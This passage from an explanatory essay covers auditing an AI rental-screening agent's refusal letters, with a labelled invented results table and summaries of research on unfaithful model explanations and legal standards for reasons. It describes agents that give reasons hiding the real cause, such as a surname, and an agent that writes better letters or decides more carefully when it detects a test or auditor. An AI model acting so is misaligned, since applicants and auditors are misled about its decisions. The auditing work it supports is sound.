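She first deletes the confidentiality instruction. In two further rounds, also without the instruction, she tells the agent that the applicant or an auditor will read the reason. The table gives invented results for each possible cause. Each entry shows how many of the 200 letters name a fact, followed by how often changing that fact reverses the refusal.

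| Condition | Landlord's instruction | Inability | Learned tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 100; 40% | 100; 40% | 100; 40% |
| Confidentiality instruction deleted | 190; 80% | 190; 40% | 105; 40% |
| Deleted, and applicant will read | 190; 80% | 190; 40% | 100; 40% |
| Deleted, and auditor will read | 190; 80% | 190; 40% | 180; 80% |

If the landlord's instruction is making the letters vague, deleting it will make them both more specific and more accurate, because the agent could already identify which facts mattered and was avoiding them.

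If the agent can't explain its decisions, deleting the instruction that kept its letters vague makes them more specific but no more accurate. The agent then writes confident letters that are often wrong. Telling the agent who will read the letters doesn't help.

If a learned tendency makes the letters vague, they stay vague after the landlord deletes the instruction. In the hypothetical result, the letters improve when the agent expects an auditor, which shows that it could already identify the deciding facts. A learned habit might also make the letters equally vague for every reader, in which case the auditor can order the agent to name the single most important fact. Accurate answers would suggest a habit, and inaccurate ones would suggest that the agent can't identify that fact.

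Real results would probably be mixed. If deleting the landlord's instruction produced 190 specific letters with a reversal rate of 55 per cent, the instruction would be part of the problem, and the agent would also be poor at explaining some cases.

### Explanations that change with a label

Researchers have used a similar method to find out whether models fit their reasons to irrelevant information. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to judge which of two summaries was better and explain why. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so there was little to choose between them. The researchers varied only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program. There were five conditions:

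- no labels
- correct labels
- swapped labels
- a credible-looking badge that carried no information
- swapped labels, followed by the correct ones after the judge had decided.

In the last condition, the judges changed their verdicts 76 to 85 per cent of the time, although the summaries stayed the same. Even when a label did not change the verdict, the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. Two of the five judges often adopted language that fit the label, while the other three rarely did.

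Whenever a correct label changed a verdict, the verdict moved towards the summary that the label favoured. Swapped labels produced almost no such movement, so the results do not show that judges simply follow labels. Tapwal and colleagues also give no margins of error, and their measures of how explanations changed depend on the program that scored the explanations.

Under their remedy, the judge first had to write notes on each summary, with quotations, and could not edit them later. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone and gave its verdict last. With this procedure, only 5 to 22 per cent of verdicts changed after the correct labels appeared. Asking the judge to reason through a list of criteria, without fixing the evidence first, helped much less and even made judges more likely to favour a padded summary. A landlord's agent that had to record its evidence about a tenant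 before deciding would have less opportunity to invent a reason afterwards, though it could still choose its evidence selectively.

### What to record when the agent decides

An auditor can rerun a decision only if the landlord has kept what went into it. He would need to save the following for each application:

- **The model and its settings.** A product name is not enough. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers requested the "latest" version of a model and did not log which version answered in their main runs. They could infer it only because a separate test on the same day had logged it.
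- **The software and hardware, if the landlord or his supplier runs the model.** *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran one model on the same chip with two different programs. Each program changed some decisions compared with a more precise calculation, but mostly for different people. Of everyone affected by either program, only 19 per cent were affected by both.
- **The instructions, word for word.** These include the landlord's private instructions and any text that the software supplier added.
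- **The inputs.** The auditor needs the application as the agent received it, in the same order, and any notes from earlier cases that the agent could see.
- **The results from other tools.** A credit report ordered six months later may differ, so the rerun should use the original.
- **The agent's intermediate steps.** If it ranked the applicants first, the auditor needs the ranking and the other applications too.
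- **Any human approval.** The record should show who approved the refusal, when, what they had in front of them, and whether they changed anything.

Instructions are the easiest of these to lose. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, use the term "rule debt" for what builds up when an organisation's rules move out of its official systems and into instructions for agents. Nobody owns these rules, keeps their earlier versions or tests them, yet the organisation remains responsible for the decisions. Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens. For example, the landlord might add "be stricter about unpaid bills" to the agent's instructions and remove it a few months later. If the applicant then complained, no one could reproduce the agent that refused her, because the earlier instructions were not kept.

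A record of human approval is also useful when a human assistant read the file and made the final decision. Rerunning the agent tests only the agent's recommendation, so the auditor has to rely on what the assistant wrote at the time for the assistant's own reasons.

### Limits of the audit

The facts in a file are often connected. If the auditor deletes the missed phone bill but leaves a credit score that reflects it, the agent may still refuse because of the bill. If she also raises the score, she has changed two facts and can't tell which one mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues used another model to check for edits that changed more than they should, and eliminated 42 per cent of the factors they had planned to test as a result. An auditor may have to treat connected facts as a group and accept a less precise answer.

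An audit of 200 cases is also too small to detect subtle discrimination. An effect the size of the religious preference that Arcuschin and colleagues found would change about seven of 200 refusals, and random variation could easily hide a difference that small.

Developers also update and retire their models. If the version that refused the applicant is no longer available, the auditor can test only its successor, which may weigh the same file differently. The landlord should therefore test a sample of letters soon after sending them instead of waiting for a complaint.

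The basic audit takes 546 runs, and repeating each one ten times under all four conditions would take more than 20,000. Checks built into the agent's normal work need less computation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system for reviewing money-laundering alerts that tests its own explanations, which suggest changes that should reverse its decision. In these tests, 58 per cent of the suggested changes did reverse it. That is better than the 41 per cent for a simpler system that only retrieved evidence, but many of the explanations still failed.

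An agent may also recognise a test because an edited file can look odd, for instance if the missed bill has gone but the phone company's reminder is still there. The agent might then decide more carefully than it does in ordinary work. The auditor can reduce this risk by making the edits consistent and mixing the test files with real applications. She should also test the letters the agent actually sent, because if the agent writes better letters when it expects an auditor, the letters it writes for her are poor evidence of what applicants receive.

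### Changing the decision to fit the explanation

An audit finds letters that leave out an influence, but it does not correct them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, published in September 2026, proposes a way to do so without retraining the model. Instead of adding the missing influence to the explanation, it removes that influence from the decision:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
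2. A second model lists the facts in the question and identifies those that the explanation does not credit.
3. The second model deletes the uncredited facts.
4. The original model answers and explains again in a new conversation, using only the shortened text. This answer replaces the first one.

The researchers measured the correlation between each fact's influence and how often the explanations credited it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In one test, each question included a user's hint about the answer. The method raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. This test suited the method because a hint is easy to separate from a question and because the researchers had selected questions where the hint had changed the model's answer.

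The second test used questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, where the facts are harder to separate. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B, and the margins of error overlapped. The smaller Qwen model's explanations cited different facts each time it answered, so removing one set of unmentioned influences often introduced others.

The method could stop an applicant's surname from influencing a refusal that the agent attributes to her phone bill. But if the letter mentions only the bill, the method would also delete her income and her 14 months in the job, which might have counted in her favour. A landlord would therefore have to specify facts that must always stay in the file. The method also doesn't correct a letter that cites a fact with no influence on the decision, because it keeps every cited fact.

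### Does the reason have to be the real cause?

All these tests assume that a good explanation names what caused the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that the law should ask for a justification instead. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to the ruling, but isn't expected to describe the firing of their neurons or their mood during the hearing. Górski thinks a bank that refuses a loan should justify its decision in the same way.

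Górski objects to technical explanations mainly on practical grounds. Developers designed them to find faults in models, and a borrower can learn little from a list of weights about what to do next. The list can also mislead her, because income may count for half of the outcome across all cases while credit history decided hers. Górski still wants her to get reasons, and he reads the right to explanation in EU credit law broadly, to include a legal justification as well as technical information. A court that relies on an expert must still give its own reasons, and he expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score.

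A sound justification can still conceal the real reason for a decision. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this with seven open models that decided legal questions. When the models had to name the law or precedent behind a verdict, they named the correct one in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers, depending on the model and the test. The researchers then replaced that authority with an unrelated one. This changed at most 22 per cent of verdicts on one set of questions about precedents, and 30 to 77 per cent on two sets of court cases. These figures could overstate the problem, because a model may know the law well enough to reach the right verdict whatever authority appears in the text. But they show that a correct citation is weak evidence that the verdict depended on the cited authority.

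*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) raises a difficulty for both sides. It argues that the law asks people for reasons largely because having to give them makes people decide more carefully, and that this does not work on machines. A machine's explanations mostly strengthen the authority of whoever made the decision, and a persuasive explanation may discourage people from challenging that decision. This objection is strongest against justifications that an agent writes after deciding, because writing them need not affect the decision. It is weaker if a failed test leads the landlord to reopen the case.

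Górski's standard would require the landlord to have a rule he can defend and to apply it openly. He might write that the applicant missed a bill in March, that he refuses anyone who missed a bill in the past year, and that he does so because such tenants have fallen behind on rent more often. He would have to check that the bill was hers and that the claim about other tenants was true, but he would not have to rerun the agent.

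A causal standard would require him to keep the records, test the letters, and withdraw any that failed, however reasonable they sounded. The two standards differ on the 14 letters in the invented audit that probably cited the wrong fact. Górski's standard could accept those letters if missed bills are a fair ground for refusal. Under the causal standard they are false, and the real ground might be a surname. The CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" supports the causal standard, at least for decisions that the GDPR covers.

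The landlord could satisfy both by treating the letter as a commitment. If the agent says a missed bill decided the case, he could ignore its recommendation and apply his published rule about missed bills to the file himself. If the rule requires a refusal, the reason in the letter is now the real one. If it doesn't, he has to offer her the flat or find another ground he is willing to state and apply to everyone else.
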